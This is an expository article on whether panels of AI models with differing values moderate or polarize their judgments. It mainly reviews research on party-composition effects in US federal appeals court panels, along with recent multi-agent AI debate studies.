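# Whether panels of AI models with differing values moderate or polarize judgments

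## What it means for a panel to moderate or to polarize

A panel is a small group that judges the same case and gives one result, by vote or by agreement. Appeals courts, juries and grant committees work this way, and software developers now build panels of AI models too. The members of a panel often start from different values. People who design panels have long hoped that members with differing values will moderate one another, and worried that like-minded members will push one another toward more extreme judgments.

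Judges on the United States federal courts of appeals decide cases in randomly assigned panels of three. *Ideological Voting on Federal Courts of Appeals* (Sunstein, Schkade and Ellman, 2004) found that in the contested areas of law it studied, panels of three Democratic appointees ruled in the liberal direction 61% of the time, compared with 34% for panels of three Republican appointees. In many of these areas, judges voted less ideologically when they sat with two colleagues from the other party (dampening) and more ideologically when they sat with two from their own (amplification). Whether the same happens when AI models with differing values judge a case together is a newer question, and it is hard to answer partly because "moderate" and "polarize" each have more than one meaning.

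### How a group of AI models reaches a verdict

A large language model is a program that predicts the next word in a text. Its developer trains it on a very large amount of writing, then trains it further to answer questions in a certain way. When given the facts of a case and instructed to decide it, the model produces a verdict and reasons one word at a time. On a panel, one model's opinion reaches another only when the software running the panel copies it into the second model's input.

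In a vote, each model answers alone and the software counts the answers. In a debate, as *Debate or Vote* (2025) defines it, the models also start by answering alone, but then read each other's answers and may revise their own over a set number of rounds, and a majority vote typically decides the final answer. Other debates run until everyone agrees. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had AI models assign blame in 1,000 everyday dilemmas from Reddit, stopping at agreement or after four rounds. In one version the models answered simultaneously. In the other they took turns, so the second model had read the first one's verdict before giving its own. The second model's independent verdict is therefore available only from the simultaneous version, where every model judged the same dilemmas alone in the first round.

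Some AI panels have already been used outside research. Microsoft offers a "Model Council" that puts the same question to GPT and Claude and summarizes where their reports agree and diverge, without having them debate. In the spring of 2026, a company called Objection launched what its founder described as a "private AI tribunal" for disputed media claims, then took the site down in late May, according to Parmar (2026) in *The Peter Thiel Ally Who Helped Kill Gawker Wanted to Save Journalism*. Landymore, in *Law School Tests Trial With Jury Made Up of ChatGPT, Grok*, describes a mock trial at the University of North Carolina where ChatGPT, Grok and Claude sat as jurors on a juvenile robbery charge. In the discussion afterwards, the philosopher Matthew Kotzen raised the question of whether predicting words amounts to anything like genuine belief, according to UNC School of Law. A panel can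 be measured without answering that question, because a model can be said to lean one way if its verdicts go that way more often than other models' verdicts on the same cases.

### Where differing values come from

The simplest way to get a mixed panel is to use models from different companies. Sachdeva and van Nuenen tested three such models, all current in early 2025, and found that they disagreed before any debate began. GPT-4.1 cleared the narrator of blame in 79% to 85% of the dilemmas, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in roughly 55% and Gemini 2.0 Flash in roughly 51%. Their reasons also differed, with GPT-4.1 appealing more to personal autonomy and honest communication, and the other two more to empathetic dialogue. But models from different companies also differ in ability and style, so it is hard to attribute such a panel's results to values alone.

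An experimenter can instead give copies of one model different personas, which are identities or sets of values assigned in the prompt. *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026) builds a jury of twelve personas drawn from a film. Personas are easy to set up and leave everything else about the model unchanged, but they may have only a shallow effect on its judgments. In the experiments of *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), agents started a discussion with different evidence and different stances, yet the majority still tended to end up at the position the underlying model gave when researchers asked it directly.

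Training can shape a model's values more deeply than a prompt can. Anthropic has written down the values and character traits it wants its model to have, and OpenAI has published its own version, as Lawfare describes. A researcher can do something similar on a small scale by training copies of one model on material that favors different values, so that the copies differ without being told to play a role.

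A split verdict does not prove that the models' values differ. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Fujie, 2026) uses a simple probability model to show that some dissent becomes nearly inevitable as the number of advisers grows, even if all of them are competent and independent. Three independent advisers who are each right 80% of the time will disagree on 48% of yes-or-no questions by chance alone.

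### Four ways a discussion can end

Suppose three panel members judge a claim for damages on a scale from −3 (firmly against the claimant) to +3 (firmly for), with 0 as neutral. Member A starts at −2, B at +1 and C at +2. Their average is +0.33, so the panel leans slightly toward the claimant. The spread below is the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a member typically is from the average.

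| | A, B, C | Average | Spread | Average outside the starting range? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | −2, +1, +2 | +0.33 | 1.70 | |
| Moderation | −1, 0, +1 | 0 | 0.82 | No |
| Group polarization | +2, +3, +3 | +2.67 | 0.47 | Yes |
| Convergence without moderation | −1, +1, +1 | +0.33 | 0.94 | No |
| One-sided convergence | −2, −2, −2 | −2 | 0 | No |

Moderation means that the group's average ends nearer the neutral point than it began. Group polarization means that the average ends further from neutral in the direction the group already leaned. Convergence means that members end closer to one another, anywhere on the scale. One-sided convergence means that a mixed panel agrees because some members adopt another's starting position. In the last row, for example, B and C move to A's position while A does not move.

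The spread shrinks in all four outcomes, so growing agreement doesn't show that a panel has moderated. According to Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #20* (2026), when eight AI models reviewed scientific papers and then read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but didn't match human ratings any better. This result shows that the models converged, but not whether they moderated or polarized.

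"Polarization" causes a second confusion because in everyday speech it means that people grow apart. *DeliberationBench* (2026), which examines how conversations with AI models change people's views, uses the word in that sense, for both a wider spread of opinion and a wider gap between Democrats and Republicans. Group polarization is different, and a group can polarize in this second sense while its members draw together, as in the table.

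To put a number on the shift, Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, a study of citizens' discussion groups, use a formula that carries over directly:

P = S × (average after − average before)

S is +1 if the group began above the neutral point and −1 if it began below. A positive P indicates polarization and a negative P moderation. For the invented panel, P is −0.33 in the moderation row, +2.33 in the polarization row and 0 for plain convergence. The last row gives −2.33, which the formula counts as very strong moderation, although the panel ended six times as far from neutral as it started. The formula goes wrong when a group crosses the neutral point and keeps moving away from it. Checking the distance from neutral as well avoids this error. Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude, in *Group-Induced Extremization*, define extremity as this distance.

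The average does not show one-sided convergence. If A and B had moved to C's position, everyone would be at +2 and P would be +1.67, a clear case of group polarization by that measure. Only the individual movements (four steps for A, one for B, none for C) show that one member prevailed.

Lamm and colleagues work through a milder version with four people on a scale from −5 to +5. They start at +5, +2, +1 and −2, and only the last person moves, to 0. The group's average rises from 1.5 to 2, so the group has become more extreme even though no member has. The members' average distance from neutral falls from 2.5 to 2. Lamm and colleagues argue that much of what early experimenters reported as groups going to extremes could come from minorities giving way like this.

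It therefore helps to check whether a result lies outside the range of starting positions. In the standard mathematical models of opinion change, each person moves to a weighted average of the opinions around them. An average can't exceed the largest number that goes into it, so A, B and C could never pass +2 by averaging. Yet *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports that discussions among some families of AI models did leave the range. Something other than averaging must explain those results, perhaps a new argument or an anchor, which is a position fixed by a model's training that its answers drift toward.

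All of these measures depend on the scale in use. Sunstein (2000), in *Deliberative Trouble?*, points out that "extreme" in this research means far along the experimenter's scale, not unreasonable by some outside standard. He also distinguishes two things that "shift" tends to cover, the group's joint decision and the views its members report privately afterwards. These can differ, since a member can sign a verdict of +3 while still privately favoring +1.

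### Who sits on the panel, and what discussion does

People often confuse whether a panel's composition changes its result with whether discussion changes its members' positions. Composition can change the result even when no member has influenced another.

Sunstein and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical in which Republican appointees vote to uphold a certain program 40% of the time, Democratic appointees do so 70% of the time, and every judge votes independently. Three Democratic appointees vote unanimously to uphold with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.343, and split two to one in favor with probability 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.441, so their panel upholds the program 78% of the time. The figure drops to 66% if one of the three is a Republican appointee, and to 35% if all three are. Majority voting alone therefore turns a 30-point gap between individual judges into a 43-point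 gap between single-party panels.

A panel effect is a change in how a member votes caused by who else sits on the panel. To detect one, researchers must know how the member would have voted otherwise. They never quite know this for appeals judges, who vote only alongside other judges and so leave no record of their solitary opinions. Sunstein and colleagues concede that they lack a clean measure of the "true" difference between the parties.

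AI panels remove that obstacle. A researcher can ask each model for its verdict alone, give it the same case again on different panels, and fill a panel with copies of a single model. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) compares each group's consensus with the average of its own three opening answers to isolate the effect of discussion, and compares mixed groups with three copies of one model to isolate the effect of composition. Discussion reduced error in all four subject areas. The paper tested accuracy, though, and a group can become more accurate while moving either toward the neutral point or away from it.

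Before-and-after comparisons also need a control for repetition, since answers may change merely because the question is asked twice. Some early experiments with human groups had people answer twice with no discussion in between, and Lamm and colleagues report that this repetition alone had no effect. AI experiments need the same control because a model's answers can vary from one run to the next.

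### Why votes do not show how extreme a view is

The court figures record which side a judge took. In most areas of law, Sunstein and colleagues counted a vote as favoring a party if the judge would grant that party any relief, so a vote to grant a plaintiff one small part of her claim counted the same as a vote to grant all of it.

Suppose B and C on the invented panel both move to +3 while A stays at −2. The average rises from +0.33 to +1.33, but the vote remains two to one for the claimant. If A instead moved from −1 to +1 on some other case, its vote would flip while its view stayed as mild as before.

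How often a judge votes liberal is some evidence of the judge's general outlook. If that outlook shifts slightly to the left, the judge will vote liberal in more cases. How many more depends on the number of close cases, and so on the docket as much as on the judge. Sunstein and colleagues write that like-minded judges "go to extremes", and their evidence is that such judges take the expected side more often. That fits group polarization on a scale of opinion, but it would also fit judges whose opinions stayed moderate and who found it easier to side with their allies in close cases.

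AI experiments that ask for a category have a similar limit. The Reddit dilemmas allow five verdicts: the storyteller is at fault, the other party is, both are, nobody is, or there is too little information. Sachdeva and van Nuenen can track which model changed its verdict and whose verdict it adopted, and so detect one-sided convergence. But they cannot tell from these verdicts whether a panel became more moderate, because the verdicts do not fall on a single scale with a neutral midpoint.

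## How judges vote on mixed and one-party panels

Much of what researchers know about panel effects among judges comes from the United States federal courts, which have three levels. A district judge presides over a trial, a court of appeals reviews the result if a losing party appeals, and the Supreme Court then hears a tiny share of those cases. In *The Pervasive Influence of Political Composition on Circuit Court Decisions*, Cohen (2024) counts about 50,000 decisions by the courts of appeals in 2020 and about seventy by the Supreme Court. Twelve of the courts of appeals each cover a region called a circuit. Their three-judge panels review the trial record and hear no new evidence.

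A circuit has many more judges than a panel has seats, so each judge sits sometimes with allies and sometimes with opponents. If judges and cases are assigned to panels at random, panels of every composition receive the same mix of strong and weak appeals on average. Any difference in their rulings that persists across many cases must then come from the judges. Researchers call this a natural experiment. It lets them compare panels without rating the strength of each appeal, which they could hardly do without relying on their own views of the law.

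### Random panels and the party of the appointing president

Researchers took random assignment for granted until Chilton and Levy (2015), in *Challenging the Randomness of Panel Assignment in the Federal Courts of Appeals*, tested it. They collected the calendars of all twelve regional circuits from September 2008 to August 2013, covering 775 judges and more than 10,000 panels. They then used a computer to draw over a billion random panels from the judges sitting at the time, and compared how Republican appointees were spread across the real and simulated panels. In several circuits, chance would rarely produce the real spread. Chilton and Levy were roughly 97% confident that chance could not explain the overall pattern.

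They did not suspect anyone of stacking panels. The people who draw up court calendars work around vacations, recusals and the preferences of semi-retired judges, and try not to give any judge several week-long sittings in a row.

Cohen replies that such departures from random assignment are small and unrelated to anything researchers study. But Chilton and Levy found them in the ideological balance of panels and advised that some earlier results may need another look. They also distinguish how judges are assigned to panels from how cases are assigned to existing panels. If cases are assigned blindly, having too many or too few one-party panels does not bias a comparison of how different panels rule. Bias is more likely when researchers compare how judges vote alongside different colleagues. If the more moderate Democratic appointees happened to sit more often with Republican appointees,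 their moderate votes could be mistaken for their colleagues' influence. A test that sorts judges only by party would not detect this.

Harry Edwards, a former chief judge of the D.C. Circuit, and Michael Livermore have called the party of the president who appointed a judge a very crude proxy for what the judge believes. Cohen agrees that the measure is noisy, but answers that noise makes the real differences look smaller. For example, a liberal judge appointed by a Republican president counts as a Republican appointee, which brings the two parties' averages closer together. On this reasoning, the gap between the parties' appointees underestimates the gap between judges with different values.

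### The 2004 study

Sunstein and colleagues collected 4,958 published decisions, with 14,874 votes, in areas of law where they expected the parties to disagree. Most of the cases date from 1995 to 2002, but the sample goes back to the 1970s where recent cases were scarce. They tested three hypotheses: a difference between Democratic and Republican appointees, dampening, and amplification.

Across the whole sample, Democratic appointees voted for the liberal side 51% of the time and Republican appointees 38%, a gap of 13 percentage points. The party of a judge's colleagues mattered about as much, since judges of either party voted for the liberal side about 14 points more often when sitting with two Democratic appointees than with two Republican appointees.

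The share of panel rulings for the liberal side also rose with the number of Democratic appointees, from 34% with none to 39% with one, 50% with two and 61% with three. A single Republican appointee on an otherwise Democratic panel was associated with an 11-point drop in liberal rulings, although the two Democratic appointees could have outvoted the third judge whenever they agreed. A single Democratic appointee on an otherwise Republican panel was associated with a rise of only five points.

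Sunstein and colleagues tested whether majority voting alone could explain the gap in liberal rulings between all-Democratic and all-Republican panels. In areas of law where rulings differed by panel composition, Republican appointees voted liberal 34% of the time and Democratic appointees 50%. Judges voting independently at those rates would produce a 23-point gap, but the actual gap was 35 points.

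This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the 34% and 50% come from judges who were already sitting with colleagues, often opponents who may have softened their votes. Suppose that judges deciding alone would vote liberal 36% and 59% of the time. Independent voting would reproduce the rulings of the one-party panels, 29% and 64% liberal, and would put the mixed panels at 40% and 53%, a few points above their actual 36% and 49%. Rulings alone are therefore weak evidence that judges affect one another's votes. Individual votes are better evidence, because if a judge votes differently with different colleagues, vote counting can't be the reason.

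In the areas where the parties differed, Democratic appointees voted liberal 45% of the time when sitting with two Republican appointees, 51% with one of each, and 63% with two Democratic appointees. With the same combinations of colleagues, Republican appointees voted liberal 30%, 35% and 44% of the time. A Republican appointee sitting with two Democratic appointees thus voted liberal almost exactly as often as a Democratic appointee sitting with two Republican appointees.

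These percentages pool twelve circuits and many years, but courts assign judges to panels at random only within one circuit at one time. A judge with two Democratic colleagues is more likely to sit on a liberal circuit, so the circuit's influence could be mistaken for the colleagues' influence. Sunstein and his coauthors ran a regression, a statistical model that separates several influences, and adjusted for the circuit and the type of case. The judge's own party and the colleagues' party both remained highly significant. They did not adjust for the year, though later researchers have.

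### Disability cases, judge by judge

The Americans with Disabilities Act forbids discrimination against people with disabilities. Sunstein and colleagues found 682 appeals under it from 1998 to 2002, one of their larger samples. The table shows the share of judges' votes for the person claiming discrimination.

| | Beside two Republican appointees | Beside one of each | Beside two Democratic appointees |
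|---|---|---|---|
| Republican appointee | 18% | 25% | 42% |
| Democratic appointee | 32% | 48% | 50% |

Compared with the middle column, Republican appointees show both dampening and amplification. They voted for plaintiffs 17 percentage points more often when outnumbered and seven points less often when all three judges shared a party. Democratic appointees show strong dampening, from 48% to 32%, but hardly any amplification. Lone Republican appointees voted for plaintiffs more often than lone Democratic appointees did, so the party of a judge's colleagues predicted the vote better than the judge's own party.

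Part of this pattern arises because judges rarely dissent. Cohen finds that 92% of published decisions are unanimous. Judges who seldom dissent have nearly the same voting record as their panel colleagues, so the 42% for lone Republican appointees had to be close to the 48% for the two Democratic appointees beside them. The percentages would be the same whether the lone judge was persuaded or disagreed but did not dissent.

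Votes followed a similar pattern in other areas of law. In affirmative action cases, Republican appointees voted to uphold a program 37% of the time on all-Republican panels and 49% of the time when one Democratic appointee joined them. In sex discrimination cases, judges from either party who were the only appointee of their party on a panel voted for plaintiffs 42% of the time, while Democratic appointees on all-Democratic panels did so 75% of the time.

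Interest in panel effects owes much to an earlier study, *Environmental Regulation, Ideology, and the D.C. Circuit* (Revesz, 1997), which found that the ideology of a judge's colleagues predicted the judge's vote better than the judge's own ideology. When industry challenged an environmental regulation, Republican majorities on the D.C. Circuit overturned the agency more than half the time and Democratic majorities less than 15% of the time.

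Sunstein and colleagues extended Revesz's data to 2002 and found that only Republican appointees' votes varied much with the party of their colleagues. Republican appointees voted against industry 27% of the time on all-Republican panels, 50% with one Democratic colleague and 63% with two. Democratic appointees ranged only from 63% with two Republican colleagues to 72% on all-Democratic panels. The imbalance may depend on who is suing. When environmental groups brought the challenge, Revesz found Democratic appointees most favorable to them on all-Democratic panels, though he had too few cases for the difference to be statistically significant. In *Depoliticizing Administrative Law*, Sunstein and Miles (2009) found that all-Democratic panels were especially likely to strike down conservative decisions by George W. Bush's administration.

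Sunstein and colleagues list nine areas in which they consider all three hypotheses supported, but three are shaky. They had 55 campaign finance cases, too few for either the party or the panel effect to be statistically significant. In cases about the constitutional protection of contracts, they had expected Republican appointees to favor the challengers more often, but Democratic appointees did so slightly more. In race discrimination cases, Republican appointees favored plaintiffs more often on all-Republican panels (43%) than on the two kinds of mixed panel (30% and 35%). This is the opposite of what the amplification hypothesis predicts, and Sunstein and colleagues say they have no good explanation for it.

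They also found that the gap between the parties' appointees was under 8 points in the Third, Fifth and Seventh Circuits and 27 points in the Ninth. Circuits with a larger party gap tended to have larger panel effects too, with a correlation of 0.70. Rare dissent alone would produce some of this correlation, because a lone judge who goes along with the majority changes their vote more often when the parties disagree more often.

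### Areas without panel effects

In three areas, Sunstein and colleagues found neither party effects nor panel effects. They expected ideological splits in criminal appeals and chose three circuits with a reputation for sharp ones, but Republican appointees voted for the defendant 33% of the time and Democratic appointees 36%, a difference that could easily be chance. In takings cases, where owners claim that the government has taken their property without fair payment, Republican appointees sided with the owner 23% of the time and Democratic appointees 20%. In challenges to federal laws under the Commerce Clause, which limits what Congress may regulate, Republican appointees voted to uphold the law 95% of the time and Democratic appointees 99%. That last difference is statistically significant but has almost no practical effect.

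Sunstein and colleagues offer two explanations for the agreement in these areas, but say they cannot tell from their data which is right. Precedent may leave appeals judges little room to differ, or the two parties' appointees may agree on the principles. In criminal cases, defendants also rarely pay for their own appeals, so they appeal even when they have little chance of winning, and a hopeless appeal gives judges nothing to disagree about. These areas reveal little about whether colleagues influence one another, since judges who already agree have no differences to reduce or amplify.

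Abortion and capital punishment cases are more informative because judges from the two parties did vote differently in them. The table gives the share of votes for the pro-choice side in 101 abortion cases and for the defendant in 181 death penalty cases.

| | Beside two Republican appointees | Beside one of each | Beside two Democratic appointees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion, Republican appointee | 50% | 48% | 53% |
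| Abortion, Democratic appointee | 68% | 71% | 73% |
| Death penalty, Republican appointee | 19% | 19% | 24% |
| Death penalty, Democratic appointee | 40% | 44% | 37% |

In abortion cases, judges' votes varied little with the makeup of the panel. The only Democratic appointee on a panel voted pro-choice 68% of the time, five points less than Democratic appointees on all-Democratic panels. In disability cases, the gap was 18 points.

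Sunstein and colleagues conclude that judges hold their views on these subjects too firmly for the other judges on a panel to sway them. This is plausible because few subjects in American law divide people as bitterly. But they had no separate measure of how strongly each judge felt, and inferred it partly from the lack of a panel effect. They also raise the possibility that a judge known to feel deeply about abortion finds it easier to dissent, because the dissent is less likely to offend the rest of the panel. The samples are also small enough to hide a modest effect. If Sunstein and colleagues are right about conviction, though, having opponents on a panel moderates votes only on questions where the members are willing to give way.

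Panel composition still mattered a great deal to the people bringing abortion cases. All-Democratic panels ruled pro-choice 78% of the time and all-Republican panels 53%. If three judges voted independently, each with a 70% chance of voting pro-choice, a majority would vote pro-choice 78% of the time. Which judges were assigned could therefore determine whether a litigant won, even where the judges had little influence on one another's votes.

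### Beyond published and contested cases

For their 2004 sample, Sunstein and colleagues picked subjects likely to divide the parties and used only published opinions, which courts reserve for decisions that set a precedent. They excluded unpublished cases, reasoning that these are mostly easy and would show smaller effects. Edwards called leaving them out "a glaring mistake" because they make up most of what the courts do.

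Cohen assembled about 670,000 decisions from 1985 to 2020, published and unpublished, on all subjects. (The journal version, Cohen (2025), uses about 640,000.) Because there were too many cases to code each ruling as liberal or conservative, she asked whether the panel favored the party that looked weaker, such as a prisoner suing prison officials or a person suing a company. About 550,000 of the cases had such a party.

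| Share of rulings for the weaker party | Three Republican appointees | Two Republican, one Democratic | One Republican, two Democratic | Three Democratic appointees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration cases | 10% | 11% | 15% | 20% |
| Criminal appeals | 11% | 12% | 14% | 16% |
| Individuals against institutions | 25% | 27% | 29% | 33% |
| All six categories | 15% | 16% | 17% | 20% |

The differences persisted when Cohen compared only panels from the same circuit in the same year, where assignment is closest to random. Across all six categories, the chance of a ruling for the weaker party was 13% on an all-Republican panel and 20% on an all-Democratic one. She also found that in civil cases between parties of similar strength, panels with more Democratic appointees were more likely to overturn the trial court.

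Sunstein and colleagues found no difference in criminal appeals in 2004, one of the exceptions to their general pattern, but Cohen's data show a gap of five points. Sunstein and colleagues could easily have missed a gap that size, because they had only 1,176 criminal cases to Cohen's 199,000. Their result is better read as ruling out a large effect than as evidence of no effect.

A panel's composition affects both published and unpublished cases, but it changes the outcome more often in published ones, which Sunstein and colleagues studied. Cohen stresses that replacing an all-Republican panel with an all-Democratic one raises the weaker party's chances by about the same proportion in published cases (45%) as in unpublished ones (47%). But the weaker party starts from a 29% chance in published cases and 10% in unpublished ones, so its chances rise by about 13 percentage points in the former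 and five in the latter. The subject of the case made less difference, as the weaker party's chances rose by 47% in civil cases on ideologically charged subjects and by 44% in the rest.

Cohen also reran her analysis on unanimous decisions alone, which are 97% of the total, and the outcome still depended on how many Democratic appointees sat on the panel. This counts against an argument by Edwards and Patricia Wald, another former chief judge of the D.C. Circuit, that the law must be deciding the case if three judges from different parties nearly always agree.

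Her main results show that panel composition affects rulings across a very wide range of cases. Because they cover rulings rather than individual votes, they don't show how much of the effect comes from judges influencing one another and how much comes from one side having more votes.

### How panel effects have changed

Sunstein and colleagues expanded their study into a book, *Are Judges Political?* (2006), which covered more than 6,000 cases in over twenty areas of law. Kastellec noted that nearly 90% of those cases dated from 1990 or later. In *Panel Composition and Voting on the U.S. Courts of Appeals over Time* (2011), he examined whether earlier judges had behaved the same way, using a random sample of about 11,500 published decisions on all subjects from 1961 to 2002.

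For most of that period, panel composition made little difference. In the early 1980s, all-Democratic and all-Republican panels both ruled for the liberal side about 45% of the time. Their rates diverged only in the second half of the decade, and by 2000–2002 they were 52% for all-Democratic panels and 29% for all-Republican ones. Kastellec connects the change to presidents choosing judges more for their ideology. Three-judge panels existed throughout, so the format produces these effects only when panel members differ enough.

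The change was also lopsided. By 2000–2002, Democratic-majority panels with one Republican appointee issued liberal rulings 17 percentage points less often than all-Democratic panels, while Republican-majority panels ruled about the same way with or without a Democratic appointee. Cohen found a smaller asymmetry in her larger dataset. Adding a Republican appointee to a Democratic panel lowered weaker litigants' success rate from 20% to 17%, while adding a Democratic appointee to a Republican panel raised it only from 15% to 16%.

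Kastellec and Sapiro-Gheiler (2026), in *Does Party Affiliation Trump Appointing President?*, analyzed 32,771 panels from 2017 to 2025. They used a language model to code the direction of each published decision, following rules that researchers had earlier applied by hand. On panels without Trump appointees, the share of conservative rulings rose from 46% with no Republican appointee to about 53% with one, 62% with two and 68% with three. A lone judge from either party shifted the result by about seven points, so the effects look more even than in earlier figures. In their longer series, from 1925 to 2025, the divergence begins in the 1970s, somewhat earlier than Kastellec had placed it.

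Kastellec and Sapiro-Gheiler also tried a finer measure of ideology than party, separating Donald Trump's appointees from those of other Republican presidents. The distinction made no detectable difference to how panels ruled, but it did to how individual judges voted. On all-Republican panels, both groups voted conservative 68% of the time. When sitting with two Democratic appointees, the other Republican appointees voted conservative 56% of the time, while Trump's appointees did so 60% of the time because they dissented more often from liberal majorities. Those extra dissents did not change the panels' rulings, since a dissent does not affect the outcome.

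The trial judge's party also matters. In *Judges Judging Judges*, Cohen and Dehejia (2025) studied more than 400,000 appeals from 1985 to 2020 and found that one-party panels were 3.5 points more likely to reverse a trial judge nominated by a president of the opposing party. Political alignment influenced reversals more over time, especially after 2000 and in published cases.

### How often composition decides a case

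The gap between all-Democratic and all-Republican panels matters less if such panels are rare. Kastellec estimated their frequency from about 20,000 cases decided from 1925 to 2004. Mixed panels became less common when one party held the presidency for a long time. By the end of Harry Truman's term in 1953, after twenty years of Democratic presidents, fewer than half of all panels included appointees of both parties, and every judge on the Ninth Circuit was a Democratic appointee. Since 1954, roughly 70% to 80% of panels have been mixed.

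Some legal scholars have proposed requiring at least one judge from each party on every panel. Kastellec doubts this would change much. Most panels are already mixed, and in the last years he studied, adding a Democratic appointee to an all-Republican panel made almost no difference. The rule would therefore have moderated only all-Democratic panels, which had heard fewer than 15% of cases since the early 1980s. In the 2017–2025 figures, the effects are even, and a lone Democratic appointee now appears to shift a Republican majority too, which weakens his argument about all-Republican panels.

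Cohen considered what would have happened if Al Gore had won the presidential elections of 2000 and 2004 and filled the seats that George W. Bush filled. About half of the cases decided from 2001 to 2020 had at least one Bush appointee on the panel. She estimated that replacing those judges with Democratic appointees would have changed about 10,000 outcomes, including some 2,500 in favor of criminal defendants and 1,500 in favor of immigrants.

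## Why one judge from the other party changes the result

On a three-judge panel, two judges who agree can decide any case without the third. Yet panels with one judge from the other party rule differently from panels whose judges all belong to one party. Legal scholars have proposed several explanations, which differ on who gives way and whether anyone is persuaded.

### What counting votes can explain

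Part of the difference is arithmetic. If three judges vote independently, with chances p, q and r of voting for the liberal side, the chance of a liberal majority is

pq + pr + qr − 2pqr

Each of the first three terms includes the outcome in which all three judges vote liberal, so the last term subtracts two of those three counts. When all the judges have the same chance p of voting liberal, the formula becomes 3p² − 2p³.

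Across the 2004 sample, Democratic appointees voted liberal 51% of the time and Republican appointees 38%. At those rates, the formula predicts liberal rulings from 32.3% of panels with no Democratic appointee, 38.5% with one, 45.0% with two and 51.5% with three. The predicted spread is 19 percentage points, but the actual spread was 27. The predictions for Republican-majority panels are within two points of the actual figures, so nearly all of the shortfall is on panels with Democratic majorities.

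The 19 points only roughly estimate how much counting contributes. Counting would explain more of the spread if sitting on mixed panels had already moderated the individual votes behind the 51% and 38%. But judges on a panel hear the same case, so their votes are correlated, and counting therefore explains less. Suppose that half of all appeals are strong and half are weak. Democratic appointees vote liberal in 81% of the strong ones and 21% of the weak ones, and Republican appointees in 68% and 8%. The overall rates are still 51% and 38%, but majority voting now produces a gap of only 12 points between all-Democratic and all-Republican panels.

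If judges voted independently, they would also dissent far more often than they do. Three judges who each had a 51% chance of voting liberal would be unanimous in only a quarter of cases, but real panels are unanimous in more than nine out of ten. Either most cases give judges little to disagree about, or judges often sign rulings they would not have chosen.

The same judge votes differently with different colleagues, which counting votes cannot explain. In *Deliberation and Strategy on the United States Courts of Appeals*, Kim examined 787 sex discrimination cases from 1995 to 2002. Democratic appointees voted for the plaintiff 78.5% of the time on all-Democratic panels, 51.5% with one Republican colleague and 41.5% with two. Republican appointees did so 26.2% of the time on all-Republican panels, 37.7% with one Democratic colleague and 44.2% with two. On mixed panels, then, the majority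 and the outnumbered judge each vote more like the other. Spitzer and Talley (2011), in *Left, Right, and Center*, consider the majority's movement more important because it changes who wins.

### The cost of dissenting

A judge who disagrees with two colleagues may still vote with them, because a dissent takes time to write, rarely changes the ruling and can strain relations with people the judge will work with for years. Sunstein and colleagues call this vote a "collegial concurrence", a term they also use for the votes of judges whom the majority has persuaded. They mention an informal understanding on many courts that judges will not dissent from one another's opinions unless they disagree very strongly. Spitzer and Talley cite research by Epstein, Landes and Posner, who found that judges dissent less often where caseloads are heavier, as one would expect if the extra work deters them.

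Revesz pointed out that a wish to avoid writing dissents would explain only why the outnumbered judge moderates. But a dissent also burdens the majority, since they may have to answer it and it makes a reversal more likely. Fischman (2007), in *Decision-Making Under a Norm of Consensus*, built a model in which a dissent burdens both sides.

In his model, each judge has a fixed leaning and each case has a strength. Together these determine which side the judge favors and how much the judge would mind voting the other way. A dissent burdens the dissenter, and it burdens each judge in the majority by the same amount or less. The judges vote one after another in random order, and each weighs this burden against the discomfort of voting for the side they don't favor.

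Suppose Democratic appointees lean +1 and Republican appointees lean −1. A judge's view of a case is this leaning plus the strength of the plaintiff's claim, and a positive view favors the plaintiff. A judge loses 1.5 points for writing a dissent and 0.5 points for facing one. The table shows who wins on each panel, with D for a Democratic appointee and R for a Republican one.

| Strength of claim | D's view | R's view | DDD | DDR | DRR | RRR |
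|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very strong (+2) | +3 | +1 | Plaintiff | Plaintiff | Plaintiff | Plaintiff |
| Strong (+0.8) | +1.8 | −0.2 | Plaintiff | Plaintiff | Plaintiff | Defendant |
| Even (0) | +1 | −1 | Plaintiff | Plaintiff | Defendant | Defendant |
| Weak (−0.8) | +0.2 | −1.8 | Plaintiff | Defendant | Defendant | Defendant |
| Very weak (−2) | −1 | −3 | Defendant | Defendant | Defendant | Defendant |

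When two Democratic appointees and one Republican appointee hear the evenly balanced claim, the Republican appointee joins the majority, because he or she would mind ruling for the plaintiff by 1 and dissenting by 1.5. With the weak claim, the Republican appointee would mind ruling for the plaintiff by 1.8 and is prepared to dissent. The Democratic appointees favor the plaintiff by only 0.2 and would mind facing a dissent by 0.5, so they agree to rule against the plaintiff.

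If the five kinds of case are equally common, Democratic appointees vote for the plaintiff 80% of the time on all-Democratic panels, 60% with one Republican colleague and 40% when outnumbered. The corresponding figures for Republican appointees are 20%, 40% and 60%. Every decision is unanimous, and a lone Republican appointee votes for plaintiffs more often than a lone Democratic appointee. Mixed panels make the judges' votes much more moderate, although no judge has changed their mind about any case.

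Fischman used 1,892 asylum appeals that the Ninth Circuit decided between 1992 and 2000 to estimate how reluctant judges are to dissent or to face a dissent. On his scale, the median Democratic and Republican appointees were 0.85 apart. Reluctance to dissent measured 1.71, about twice that distance, and reluctance to face a dissent measured 1.36. Although 95% of the decisions were unanimous, he estimated that all three judges had agreed from the start in only about 49% of cases. When panels compromised, they adopted the outnumbered judge's position roughly a third of the time.

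He also estimated how individual judges would vote if they decided alone. Judge Reinhardt voted for asylum in 62% of his cases but would have done so in 92% alone, while Judge Wallace voted for it in 4% and would have done so in 1% alone. In simulations, panels of three ruled more moderately and more predictably than single judges.

In 977 sex discrimination and harassment cases, the burden of writing a dissent was again large, but Fischman could not distinguish the burden a dissent places on the majority from zero. He reports that about a third of the compromises in these cases also settled on the outnumbered judge's position. The two results are hard to reconcile, because in his model a majority that bears no burden from a dissent never gives way.

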